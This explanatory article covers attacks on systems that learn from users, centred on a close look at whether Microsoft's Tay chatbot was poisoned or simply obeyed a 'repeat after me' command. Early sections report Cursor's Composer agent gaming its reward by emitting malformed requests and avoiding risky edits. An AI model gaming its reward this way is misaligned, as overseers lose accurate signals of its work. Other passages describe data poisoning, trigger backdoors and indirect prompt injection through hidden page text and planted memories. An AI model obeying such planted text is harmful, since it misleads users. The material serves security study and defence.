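# Online learning from untrusted users: Microsoft's Tay and later cases

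## How systems learn from users, and how users can steer them

Many computer systems change their behaviour in response to what their users send them. A spam filter adjusts when someone marks a message as junk, a shopping site reorders its suggestions after a purchase, and some AI assistants save notes about the people they work for. Engineers call it online learning when a system updates continuously from the inputs it receives in use. Such a system is vulnerable to users who want it to learn the wrong thing. The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post abuse. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), a security paper, had already pointed out that an online learner changes over time by definition, which gives an adversary a chance to shape the change.

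### The learning loop

A system that learns online from its users repeats four steps. A user does something, the system records it, a rule turns the record into an update, and the next user interacts with the updated system.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with AI built in, has described one such loop in unusual detail. Its Tab model guesses a programmer's next edit and shows the guess as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts with the Tab key or ignores. Cursor then trains the model by reinforcement learning, which means adjusting it to collect more of a numerical reward. In the simplified rule that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

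0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is above zero exactly when *p* is above 25%. Training therefore pushes the model to show what users accept more than a quarter of the time and to hold back the rest. (The real rule also takes account of the size of the suggestion, among other things.) By Cursor's own figures, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

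That rule doesn't take into account who accepted or rejected a suggestion, or why. Suppose honest programmers accept a certain kind of suggestion 40% of the time. If more than three in eight of the people who see it collude to reject it every time, acceptance drops below 25%, and the model learns to withhold something that honest users wanted. This example is hypothetical, and Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so attackers would need either a very large group or a kind of suggestion that few other people see.

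The feedback signal, meaning whatever the operator treats as evidence of a good or bad output, can mislead a system even when every user is honest. Cursor runs a similar loop for Composer, its coding agent. At first it discarded examples in which Composer made a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer then learned to produce broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because it no longer received a bad score for them. Later it drifted towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers caught both problems and changed the rule. The updates had followed the rule as written, and a hostile user can deliberately exploit the same gap between what a rule rewards and what the operator wants.

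Operators often protect themselves by giving little weight to one odd rating and much more to a thousand matching ones. That works only if the thousand ratings come from separate people, and one party can control many accounts that pose as different people, called Sybil accounts. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* showed that in peer-to-peer networks, where computers cooperate without a central manager, such attacks are always possible without some central authority, except under unrealistic assumptions. A company that runs a chatbot or a shop is a central authority, so it could in principle check identities, but free sign-up with an email address verifies very little. Identity checks also wouldn't stop a thousand real people who agree on a plan in a forum.

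### Where the system keeps the lesson

How far a bad lesson spreads depends on where the system stores it.

One place a system can store what it learns from users is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the output. If the system continuously updates weights shared by all users, a bad lesson can reach the next user, and then everyone, before staff have reviewed it. If each user trains a separate system, such as a personal spam filter, the damage is limited to that user. But Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that each separate copy learns from little data and can't adapt to a new attack until it is exposed to one, whereas a pooled system can adapt for everyone at once.

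Batch retraining also changes the weights, but at intervals and from collected data. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, assumes that an organisation retrains its filter on everyone's mail, perhaps weekly. An attacker's mail doesn't affect the filter until the next retraining, but then it affects the whole organisation. Staff have time to inspect the data before then, though they may find little to object to. Even if someone labels the messages by hand, the attacker's mail still enters the training data, correctly labelled as spam.

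Cursor's loops fall somewhere between the two. The company calls them "online" and "real-time", but it collects a batch of interactions before computing new weights. For Composer, the full cycle takes about five hours, including tests before release. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor works quickly because its training method gives reliable updates only when the data come from the same version of the model that it is updating. This leaves little time for human review, and a test for lost coding skill may well miss a planted preference.

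Few language models learn this fast. According to Jackson and colleagues, most other providers train on fixed datasets or the work of paid labellers and release a new model every few months. Letta also describes the weights of deployed language models as frozen, with Cursor's Tab as the one notable exception. Letta has a stake in the comparison because it builds agents around stored memory.

Agents can also learn through memory, which is text or records that an agent saves and reads again in later tasks while its weights stay the same. *Continual learning for AI agents* (Chase, 2026) distinguishes learning in the model, in the "harness" (the code and fixed instructions around the model) and in the "context", which includes memory. Lessons in the weights or the harness reach every copy of the agent, whereas a memory can belong to one agent, one user, a team or a whole organisation, according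 to LangChain, Chase's company. A false note in one customer's file misleads the agent about that customer's affairs, while the same note in a company-wide file misleads it when it works with any employee. However, a person can read a note and delete it, which nobody can do with a single lesson in the weights.

### Four ways to misuse a shop assistant

People often say that users "taught" a chatbot something when it learned nothing. Suppose an online kitchenware shop has a chat assistant that reads product pages to answer questions and approves refunds for damaged goods based on a photo. Every night, the shop retrains it on the answers that customers rated helpful.

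**Poisoning.** A kettle maker opens several hundred accounts, asks the assistant for the best kettle, and marks the answer as helpful whenever it names the maker's own brand. After a few nights, the assistant recommends that kettle to other customers. The US standards institute NIST uses the term "poisoning" for interference with a model during training, such as inserting malicious data (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Machine Learning*). Poisoning can also plant a flaw that stays dormant until an input contains a chosen trigger, as described in *Poison Training Data*, part of MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques. Researchers call such a flaw a backdoor. For example, the assistant might grant a discount only to someone who types a certain odd phrase.

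In an **evasion** attack, a customer might add faint marks to a photo of an undamaged kettle. A human would see nothing wrong, but the assistant classifies the marks as a crack and pays out. The assistant doesn't learn from the photo, so it treats the next customer's photo as it would have before.

Vassilev and colleagues use the term *indirect prompt injection* for attacks that plant instructions in material an assistant reads, rather than sending them to the assistant directly. For example, a seller might hide white text on a product page telling any AI that reads the page to call a rival's kettle unsafe. When a customer asks for a comparison, the assistant reads the page and follows the hidden instruction as if the customer had written it. Every customer whose question leads to that page gets the same false warning until someone deletes the text.

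As a joke, a user types "repeat after me" followed by a slur, then posts a screenshot of the reply. The reply is embarrassing, but the assistant only did what the user asked, and its replies to other customers don't change. A screenshot can't show whether the assistant was copying a user's words or had learned them through poisoning, which limits what anyone can conclude about Tay from screenshots.

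The shop would have to respond differently to each of the four problems. It would need to fix poisoning by rolling back to an earlier version or retraining without the fake ratings. Rolling back would not fix the other three, because the earlier version has the same faults.

Memory makes these distinctions less clear. If the hidden text instructs the assistant to *remember* that the rival's kettle is unsafe, and the assistant saves this in its notes, a single injection has a lasting effect. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons to try to make assistants remember those companies as trusted sources.

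### A classification of attacks

The shop example sorts attacks by method, but *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), which extends their 2006 paper, sorts them by three properties.

- *Influence*: does the attack change what the system learns? A "causative" attack works through the training data. An "exploratory" attack leaves training alone and exploits weaknesses that the system already has.
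- *Type of harm*: an "integrity" attack gets bad items through, and an "availability" attack gets good items blocked.
- *Specificity*: a "targeted" attack aims at one particular item or victim, and an "indiscriminate" attack at a broad class. The authors treat this as a spectrum.

The properties vary independently, which gives eight kinds of attack. Applied to a spam filter, they look like this:

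| Influence and harm | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, integrity | Train the filter to pass one planned spam message | Train it to pass any one of many variants |
| Causative, availability | Train it to block a competitor's bid | Train it to block ordinary mail until the user switches it off |
| Exploratory, integrity | Disguise one chosen spam message | Try many messages and see which get through |
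| Exploratory, availability | Forge one person's address on a spam campaign, so that bounces and angry replies bury their inbox | Do the same to any of several people |

In a simple causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends harmless mail that reads "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that considers only which words occur can't distinguish the two messages. If it has learned from the harmless version that these words belong in ordinary mail, it may let the advertisement through. For the attack to work, the filter has to retrain before the advertising campaign starts. The attack works badly for words such as "Viagra" that strongly suggest spam.

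The scheme fits filters better than chatbots. Poisoning the shop assistant is clearly causative influence, but recommending the wrong kettle neither lets a bad item through nor blocks a good one. Later authors have broadened the middle category. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, added privacy, for attacks that extract confidential information from a learner. Vassilev and colleagues count any output that serves the attacker's aims as an integrity violation. The question about influence has needed the least revision, and it also separates poisoning from other attacks.

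In 2011 Huang and colleagues wrote that the known attacks by real spammers were mostly exploratory integrity attacks, or evasion, and the SpamBayes poisoning attacks in the same literature were the researchers' own experiments. Vassilev and colleagues still consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world, because the attacker needs some control over training. The three real cases they list are Tay, Google's Gmail spam filter and VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious software. On their account, all three kept updating on what outsiders sent, so an attacker already had some of that control.

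### Why operators accept the risk

An operator can prevent users from poisoning a system by no longer updating it, but the system will then become outdated as people coin words, shops change their stock, and tastes shift. Many learning methods assume that future data will resemble the training data, but Barreno and colleagues observe that this is often untrue of real data, even without an attacker. Freezing the system also leaves it open to a different kind of attack. Spammers, for example, can keep rewording their messages until one gets past a frozen filter.

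Real users also provide feedback that operators struggle to get elsewhere. Cursor trains on programmers' real reactions because it can simulate a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but simulating the programmer is much harder. In the company's own tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but Cursor has a reason to continue because it can release several improved versions a day.

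Operators can limit how far new data may move the system. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that the more a designer fixes in advance, the less an attacker can change, but the less honest users can teach the system. They also warned that gradual attacks may be hard to detect. Huang and colleagues later described one such attack, which they call "boiling frog" poisoning. It targets a detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like in order to spot denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic to knock it offline. The attacker adds useless traffic along the route he plans to flood, increasing the amount each week as the detector retrains. When the extra traffic grew by 5% or 15% a week, the detector missed significantly more floods within a few weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% took many weeks to do the same damage but was harder to notice. A limit on the size of each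 update might not have stopped such a gradual attack.

AI agents face the same trade-off in less familiar work. An agent here is a system built on a language model that takes actions, such as browsing, running code or sending messages. It learns on the job if its work leaves a lasting change in its behaviour, whether through its weights or its memory. Such an agent reads strangers' web pages and takes instructions from people it cannot vet. If it learns the wrong thing, it may make a wrong payment or delete a file, where a chatbot would have produced a rude reply. Spam filters, recommenders and chatbots have dealt for years with people who try to corrupt what they learn. What does their record imply for agents that learn on the job?

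## What happened to Tay, and whether it learned

Researchers often classify the attack on Tay as poisoning, and Vassilev and colleagues list it among their three real cases. Calling it poisoning implies that abusive messages changed what Tay later wrote to other people. Tay did post abuse, but users had dictated much of it word for word a moment earlier, and a program can repeat dictation without learning from it.

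### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft's research division and its Bing search team launched Tay on 23 March 2016. They gave it the persona of a 19-year-old American woman and aimed it at people aged 18 to 24, who could chat with it on Twitter or on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. It answered messages, played simple games and captioned photos. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Microsoft had trained it on anonymised public data, and that it was a research project that might never become a product.

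The most detailed timeline of that afternoon comes from Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, who went through Twitter and message-board threads for his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11:00, users of /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan, started a thread about Tay. They spent almost six hours trying to provoke it, essentially at random, and Thomas saw no sign that they knew how it worked. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered a command by accident. If someone wrote "repeat after me" and then supplied a sentence, Tay posted it. Five minutes later, someone put instructions on /pol/, with an example showing that the command worked.

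Thomas doesn't give a time zone for the threads. Tay left Twitter at 4:20 am GMT on Thursday with a message about needing sleep, according to The Drum, a marketing magazine. By then the instructions had been public for nearly seven and a half hours if Thomas's times are US Eastern, or less than four and a half if they are Pacific. Either way, Tay had already been running for at least about half of its roughly sixteen hours when the instructions appeared.

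The Verge, a technology news site, counted more than 96,000 tweets from Tay, about a hundred a minute over sixteen hours. They included praise for Hitler, Holocaust denial, hatred of feminists and the claim that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job. The press coverage gives many examples of abusive tweets but no count of them, so readers can't tell from it what share of Tay's output was abusive.

Microsoft deleted many of the offensive tweets. On Friday, 25 March, its head of research, Peter Lee, published an apology in which he wrote that the company was "deeply sorry" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Lee said Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was confident it could better anticipate malicious users.

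Five days later, on 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test. Tay posted a few tweets about smoking cannabis, then got stuck in a loop and sent "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Each of these tweets contained Tay's own username, so they filled the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. The message looks like a stock reply to people who write too quickly, and Tay was probably sending it to itself. Microsoft took the bot offline again and made the account private. It released a successor called Zo in December 2016 and made no public attempt to revive Tay.

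### The evidence that users taught Tay

Microsoft advertised Tay as a bot that learned. Before the launch, Microsoft researcher Kati London said in an interview that Tay got smarter the more people talked to it, as Alex Kantrowitz recalled in BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*. Tay's Twitter profile, which Leith (2016) quotes in *Leith on life*, included the same claim in almost the same words. Anyone who read the profile could reasonably expect their messages to Tay to affect what it wrote to others.

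However, the slogan had a longer version. In The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016), it ends "so the experience can be more personalized for you". Fortune also reported that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to particular people. That is a narrower kind of learning. If Tay kept separate notes on each user, a troll could spoil his own conversations with it but not anyone else's.

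Microsoft may have planned shared learning as well. In his apology, Lee wrote that the company had expected the AI to keep getting better as more people interacted with it. This could describe either online learning or batch retraining, and the difference matters because Tay ran for only sixteen hours. If Microsoft planned to retrain Tay weekly, for example, nothing that users wrote on the Wednesday could have affected its weights before the shutdown.

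Kantrowitz's examples suggest that Tay was repeating users' words on command, although he wrote that it absorbed racist remarks as part of its learning process until it began to produce them on its own. In one example, a user tries to get Tay to make an antisemitic remark, and Tay's reply avoids the subject. The user then starts the "repeat after me" game, and Tay posts the remark. Kantrowitz notes that many of the most glaring examples follow this pattern. If Tay had already learned to make such remarks, the user wouldn't have needed the game. The exchange also suggests that whatever kept Tay off the subject in ordinary conversation didn't apply to text it was copying.

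Some outside experts agreed that Tay had learned from its users. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher, said that Tay's behaviour was understandable because it was imitating deliberately offensive people and Microsoft hadn't given it any understanding of what was inappropriate. He compared it to IBM's Watson, a question-answering system that began to swear after processing the Urban Dictionary, a website of slang. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because Watson picked up its bad language from that website's text, not from a crowd of users trying to corrupt it. Yampolskiy also hadn't examined Tay, and was explaining how such a system could go wrong in general.

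The most influential version of the learning account is MITRE's, because security researchers use its catalogue of attacks as a reference. The Tay entry goes back to the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE launched in 2020. According to the matrix's *Case Studies Page*, Tay used its conversations with Twitter users as training data, ordinary users coordinated to exploit this, and the poisoned data led Tay to generate more abuse. MITRE's fuller record, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, adds that users skewed Tay's dataset with the "repeat after me" command, and that Tay then repeated the abuse unprompted to innocent users.

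To prove that Tay learned, someone would need to show that this last claim is true. But the record contains no example of an innocent user who received such a message, and no log or test that supports the claim. The *Case Studies Page* cites only two sources for Tay: Lee's apology, which doesn't mention "repeat after me", and IEEE Spectrum's retrospective *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). The page names who reported each of its other ten cases, but not who reported Tay.

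Microsoft's part in the catalogue makes the entry harder to judge. When it launched the catalogue, Microsoft said that it and MITRE had vetted the contents to make sure the attacks worked against real systems. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*, the company "mined its experience with the Tay chatbot" for the project, so the entry is not independent confirmation of Microsoft's account. Microsoft's engineers could see Tay's logs, however. If they checked them before approving the entry, it would be the best evidence that Tay learned, but nothing in the entry indicates that they did.

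For comparison, Thomas's blog quotes an anonymous developer whose small chatbot turned racist a day or two after he switched it on. He read the logs and traced the change to one particularly hostile user. He left the bot running, and a few months later it was less racist but still made occasional racist remarks. His account is an unverified comment on a web forum, but it describes a record linking one person's messages to the bot's later replies to other people, which the Tay case lacks.

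### The evidence that Tay copied

Davi Ottenheimer made the strongest claims that Tay was copying users. In *Repeat After Me* (2016), a post on his security blog flyingpenguin, he describes a user writing "repeat after me", after which Tay replied that it would do its best. The user then supplied something offensive, Tay posted it, and the user took a screenshot of that last step alone, which made the remark look like Tay's own. The earlier messages stayed on Twitter, so anyone who opened the full thread could see the dictation.

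Ottenheimer says he analysed tens of thousands of tweets and found that dictation caused almost all of the objectionable ones. He calls the command a backdoor, meaning an unguarded way in that the developers had left open, not the kind that attackers plant by poisoning training data. If he is right, the press was wrong to report that users had taught Tay anything, because Microsoft had left on a function that let any stranger write its tweets.

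His evidence is weaker than his conclusion. He doesn't explain how he selected or classified the tweets, and he describes the sample he posted as small and non-random. He says in one place that *any* objectionable statement began with the command, and in another that this was *almost always* true. He also claims that The Verge reached the same conclusion. In the passage he quotes, The Verge attributes many of Tay's nastiest tweets to copying. But he leaves out the next sentence, which Exploring Possibility Space includes, where The Verge says that some of Tay's weirder tweets came unprompted.

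Thomas investigated after seeing Ottenheimer's posts. In his first version, he wrote that the dictated text had entered Tay's language system, where it became available for later conversations, and that further trolling reinforced it. This was close to what MITRE later recorded. At 5:25 pm the same day, he added a note saying he now thought this was wrong. He had searched for later uses of the dictated text and found none. As far as he could tell, Tay repeated the text once, and people then spread it through retweets and screenshots.

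Thomas acknowledged that he had no access to Tay's code, test results or procedures, and he called his claims extrapolations from the evidence and from his own experience with software teams. He didn't say how many conversations he had searched. Not finding something in a partial search of a partly deleted record is modest evidence that it didn't happen. But he started out believing the opposite, so he is less likely to have simply found what he was looking for.

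A day or so later, Thomas tried to work out where the command had come from. A reader had told him that chatroom bots of the 1990s had a similar feature. Many of these bots used AIML, a language for writing chatbot rules. Each rule pairs a pattern with a response, which the bot sends when a user's message matches the pattern. A rule can also copy part of the message into the reply, and a "repeat" command needs nothing more. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas reported that ALICE, a well-known free chatbot, had rules for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this". He concluded that Microsoft had used ALICE's rules or a similar set and had forgotten to remove the "repeat" rules.

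The title overstates what the test showed. When Thomas typed "repeat this" and some text into an online version of ALICE, it copied the text. When he typed "repeat after me", the phrase that worked on Tay, it returned only three dots. In an older set of ALICE rules, the response to that phrase was a request to have a proper conversation and stop playing word games. Thomas therefore showed that copying commands were an old and familiar feature of chatbots, but not that Tay contained ALICE's rules. Ottenheimer later presented the result as "scientific proof" anyway. The two writers also relied on each other, since Thomas credited Ottenheimer with the discovery and Ottenheimer cited Thomas as confirmation.

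It is also unclear whether Microsoft forgot the command or built it on purpose. Thomas guessed that developers had used it for testing. Kantrowitz treats it as one of Tay's games, along with a function that circled a face in a photo and added a message, which users tried on a picture of Hitler. Ars Technica, another technology site, suggested that Tay might even have learned to copy users. The answer affects how much blame Microsoft's testers deserve, but in every case a user could get an offensive tweet without first changing anything Tay had stored.

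Coca-Cola had already shown that copying alone can cause a scandal. In an early 2015 advertising campaign, the company invited people to reply to negative tweets with the hashtag #MakeItHappen. An automated system then arranged the words of the negative tweet into a cheerful picture, such as a dog, and posted it from Coca-Cola's account. Staff at the news site Gawker noticed that the system would do this to a white-supremacist slogan, so they wrote a bot that fed it lines from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Coca-Cola's account posted those too, until the company suspended the campaign. Because the system had not learned anything from the tweets, switching off the function ended the problem.

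### Replies that nobody dictated

Copying can't explain everything that Tay posted. The best-documented exception is a reply, reported by The Guardian, about the comedian Ricky Gervais. A user asked whether Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, whom it described as the inventor of atheism. Thomas recovered the thread from Google's stored copy and confirmed that no "repeat after me" came before the reply. When another user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. Tay also insulted Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, apparently without a user dictating it.

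Such replies, which journalists called unprompted, may have come from material that Microsoft put into Tay before the launch rather than from users that day. According to a news report that flyingpenguin quotes, Microsoft said it had mined Tay's responses from public data. Public data from the internet contain plenty of remarks about Hitler. From such data, a bot would also learn which words tend to appear together, but not which combinations are absurd or cruel.

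To explain the Gervais reply, Thomas suggested that if the user had asked whether Gervais was a Christian, Tay might have answered that he learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. That sentence has the same structure as the actual reply, but most readers would have found it merely odd. The reply about the Holocaust could have a similar explanation. "It was made up" is a natural-sounding answer to almost any question about whether something happened, and a bot that picks plausible phrases might have said the same about the moon landing. These explanations are guesses, but they assume only the ordinary faults of chatbots at the time.

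If ordinary abusive messages had quickly changed Tay, it should have become noticeably worse during the first six hours of trolling from /pol/, before the trick became public. Thomas thought it hadn't. This is evidence against fast learning from conversation, but it isn't decisive. The trolls may have sent too few of the messages Tay received in those hours to outweigh everyone else's. Thomas was also judging from the threads he had found, without measuring Tay's replies over time.

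There is better evidence that people wrote some of Tay's replies by hand. Users kept asking it about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game industry. Tay answered with one of a couple of almost identical tweets that rejected Gamergate and said all genders were equal, according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. Ars Technica found that Tay also gave safe, canned answers about Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014. A bot that composed each reply from scratch would be unlikely to repeat itself so closely on exactly the subjects that worried its makers.

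The canned answers show that part of Tay ran on rules, which makes it easier to believe that the copying command was also a rule. They don't rule out learning, since a bot can use fixed rules for some subjects and learned replies for the rest. They also show that Microsoft's precautions were selective. Tay defended gender equality to people who asked about Gamergate, but it also tweeted an insult at Zoe Quinn, one of the campaign's main targets, because another user had prompted it to.

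The Gamergate replies also complicate the evidence. Abby Ohlheiser, who covered the story for The Washington Post, suspected that Microsoft's staff had begun to edit or influence Tay's tweets during the day. If she was right, Tay's own developers changed its behaviour between morning and evening, so someone comparing early and late tweets couldn't attribute all of the difference to users.

Copying is the best explanation for most of the notorious tweets whose threads people checked. For the rest, material from before the launch is at least as likely a source as learning.

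Tay may also have learned some abusive language from users, but nobody outside Microsoft has published an example of Tay later repeating one person's dictated phrase to someone else.

### Microsoft's three explanations

Microsoft gave three differing explanations in two days. It first blamed learning, in a statement that Ingram (2016) reported on the Thursday in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." The same day, a spokesperson told eWeek (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*) that users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", which sounds more like the misuse of a function. On the Friday, Lee wrote that a coordinated attack by a subset of people had exploited a vulnerability.

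Lee never named the vulnerability. He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack", and that its engineers were working to fix the vulnerability. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter reported that the company had discovered the "repeat after me" trick, but Lee's post doesn't mention the phrase.

Lee's wording fits the copying account slightly better. An unguarded command is a specific weakness that engineers can remove, whereas a tendency to imitate users would result from the whole design, and Microsoft had advertised that tendency. Lee also apologised for offensive images as well as words, and the images probably came from the photo game, which required no learning. But he could equally have meant that Tay lacked a filter on the messages it learned from. He also wrote in the post that AI systems feed off both positive and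 negative interactions with people, which readers could easily take as a description of what happened to Tay.

The company also had reasons to be vague. Security teams often avoid describing a weakness before they have fixed it, and on that Friday Microsoft still intended to bring Tay back. The phrase "coordinated attack" drew attention to the users, and admitting that strangers could dictate tweets would have been more embarrassing than saying that an AI had learned bad behavior from them. These reasons don't prove that Lee was hiding anything, but they make his silence about the command poor evidence that it was unimportant.

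The word "coordinated" is only partly accurate. The instructions on /pol/ were an invitation to join in, and Kantrowitz reported that users of 8chan, a similar forum, took part as well. But he also described people who joined after they saw that Tay would post almost anything. According to Thomas, the trolls on /pol/ had no common method before 16:50. A single person could have produced any one of the dictated tweets, and the crowd mainly added volume and publicity.

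### What outsiders cannot check

Microsoft has not published Tay's code, training data or logs, and outsiders disagree about what kind of program it was. A commenter on Thomas's blog claimed to have worked on an early version at Microsoft and wrote that Tay was a search engine and had nothing to do with AI. Nobody has verified the commenter's identity, but the description is plausible because many chatbots of the period chose their replies from a large store of existing sentences.

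If Tay worked like that, "learning" would mean storing a user's sentence and later retrieving it as a reply to somebody else, without any change to the bot's weights. One hostile sentence could then reappear word for word in a stranger's conversation, which would match MITRE's description of unprompted abuse. The repetition would be easy to trace, because the same sentence would appear first in a user's message and later in one of Tay's. If Tay instead adjusted the weights of a model, the influence of any one message would be much harder to find.

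Settling the question would require the complete tweets with their threads, in order, and a record of every update to Tay during those sixteen hours. The public has mostly screenshots, which the trolls selected. Microsoft deleted many of the originals, and conversations in direct messages or on Kik and GroupMe were never public. Meta, by contrast, published conversations with BlenderBot 3, its 2022 chatbot, from users who had agreed to share them. Microsoft has released no comparable data for Tay, and after ten years it seems unlikely to do so.

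### XiaoIce and Zo

Microsoft's XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot with a similar persona launched in 2014, did much better than Tay. Kantrowitz noted that the company had released similar bots in China and Japan and had never seen anything like the attack on Tay. XiaoIce had far more time to fail as Tay did, but it didn't, which suggests that a bot that talks to the public won't inevitably learn the worst from it.

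Reports differ on how many people used XiaoIce. Lee wrote in his apology that it had some 40 million users. Ars Technica wrote instead that XiaoIce had held more than 40 million *conversations* since late 2014, apparently without a major incident. Lee's figure is more plausible. Forty million conversations over about sixteen months would be roughly 80,000 a day, but Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* cites a 2015 New York Times report that millions of young Chinese people exchanged messages with XiaoIce every day. Ars Technica may have misread Lee's figure. Fortune put the number at 15 million people, but only for the social network Weibo, so it could also be correct.

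The comparison has limited value, because XiaoIce and Tay differed in several ways. People often confided in XiaoIce about broken hearts and lost jobs. Someone who wants comfort has little reason to corrupt the bot, and an offensive reply in a private chat embarrasses its maker less than a public tweet. China's internet is also heavily censored, which discourages users from provoking a bot into political remarks and gives its operator a strong reason to filter them. Microsoft hasn't said whether XiaoIce had a copying command or learned from users in the same way as Tay.

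In the summer of 2017, the Chinese company Tencent removed XiaoIce and another chatbot, BabyQ, from its messaging service QQ after users shared screenshots of unpatriotic answers. When a user asked XiaoIce about its "Chinese dream", a slogan of President Xi Jinping's, it reportedly replied that its dream was to go to America. Some commentators assumed that users had taught it to say this. As with Tay, the screenshots can't confirm that.

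Microsoft designed Zo, Tay's English-language replacement, to be more cautious and tried to keep it away from politics and religion entirely. Even so, in a July 2017 chat with a reporter about health care, Zo called the Quran very violent. The reporter hadn't dictated the remark, and there was no sign of an organised campaign behind it. The most likely source is the conversational data Microsoft used to build Zo, and some of Tay's stranger replies may have had the same origin.

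## Four views of what the record shows

Nobody outside Microsoft can check what changed inside Tay, and people have drawn different lessons from the case. Some think that any system the public can teach will end up learning from whoever tries hardest to corrupt it. Others blame a forgotten command. A third group accepts trolls as part of running a public service, and a fourth worries more about well-meaning users than about trolls. Each view leads to different advice for someone building an agent that keeps learning while in use.

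### An open learning loop will be captured

In TechRepublic's *Why Microsoft's Tay AI bot went wrong*, Roman Yampolskiy said Tay's behavior "was to be expected". He thought a system designed to learn from its users would come to reflect them, and that the problem would "continue to happen". The Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) likewise called the outcome "all but inevitable", and said a notice asking people not to send Tay racist tweets wouldn't have deterred the trolls.

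Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, adds an explanation of why people set out to misuse these systems. He worked on protecting Google's services from abuse, and he tells designers to assume that "any feedback mechanism will be weaponized to attack legitimate users and content". He says attackers start as soon as they realise that a system uses feedback to penalise people, some to take down a competitor and others for revenge. In 2017, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to push it down the app stores' rankings.

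Neither man combines the two arguments, but together they make a strong case. Anyone who can send input to a public learner has some influence over what it does later, and people may want that influence for money, revenge or amusement. Honest users give feedback casually, while people with a plan send a lot of it and can change their approach until something works. The system can't tell the two groups apart, so it eventually learns what the most determined group wants it to learn.

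If this is right, developers should not let their systems learn from the public. An agent might learn from the company that uses it, but not from customers, strangers' emails or web pages.

The weak step is the claim that the system can't tell the groups apart. Neither Bursztein nor Yampolskiy claims that a well-defended system must fail. Bursztein's rule is about what attackers will try, and he follows it with advice on how to stop them. Yampolskiy said that designers need to teach a system explicitly what isn't appropriate, as people do with children.

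### Tay was an ordinary software defect

Louis Rosenberg, the founder of Unanimous AI, told TechRepublic that Tay was like a parrot in a seedy bar, picking up bad words and repeating them without understanding them. Davi Ottenheimer also compared Tay to a parrot, but he wrote on flyingpenguin that users hadn't taught it to parrot anything, because Microsoft had designed it to do so and left the function unprotected. He likened the "repeat after me" command to a shop's card reader that still accepts the engineers' test cards, so that when someone eventually leaks one, anybody can shop without paying.

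Russell Thomas argued on Exploring Possibility Space that the command hadn't come from Tay's AI because it was "too imperative". He reasoned that software that makes small talk doesn't also work well at carrying out orders, so a developer had probably written the command as a fixed rule. Ordinary checks should then have found and removed the rule before the launch, whether or not anyone at Microsoft had thought about trolls. Thomas thought a failure of these checks was a more likely cause than the oversight Peter Lee described in his apology, and he suggested that the research team might have had no engineers dedicated to quality checks.

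If Ottenheimer and Thomas are right, the most famous case of a corrupted learner involved little or no learning, and it is almost no evidence about whether learning from the public is safe. On their view, someone building an agent should worry first about who can give it orders. Ottenheimer complained that the function lacked authentication, meaning any check on who was using it. An agent that obeys instructions in a stranger's email has a similar fault, and freezing its weights and switching off its memory wouldn't fix it.

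The defect view is narrow, as Thomas recognised. He wrote that persistent trolling can poison a social bot, but that he didn't believe it was the main cause of Tay's worst tweets. So the defect view removes the best-known evidence for capture but provides none against it. It also can't explain attacks on systems that certainly do learn, such as spam filters.

### Hostile input is a running cost

MSPoweruser's *Here's how Tay went wrong, and what Microsoft is doing about it* reprints the end of Lee's apology, where he argued for trying again. He wrote that Microsoft couldn't foresee every way people might misuse a bot without learning from its mistakes, and that getting AI right means testing it repeatedly with many people, often in public. On this reasoning, a company that waits until it has anticipated every attack will never release a bot, so it should proceed in small steps and fix what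 goes wrong.

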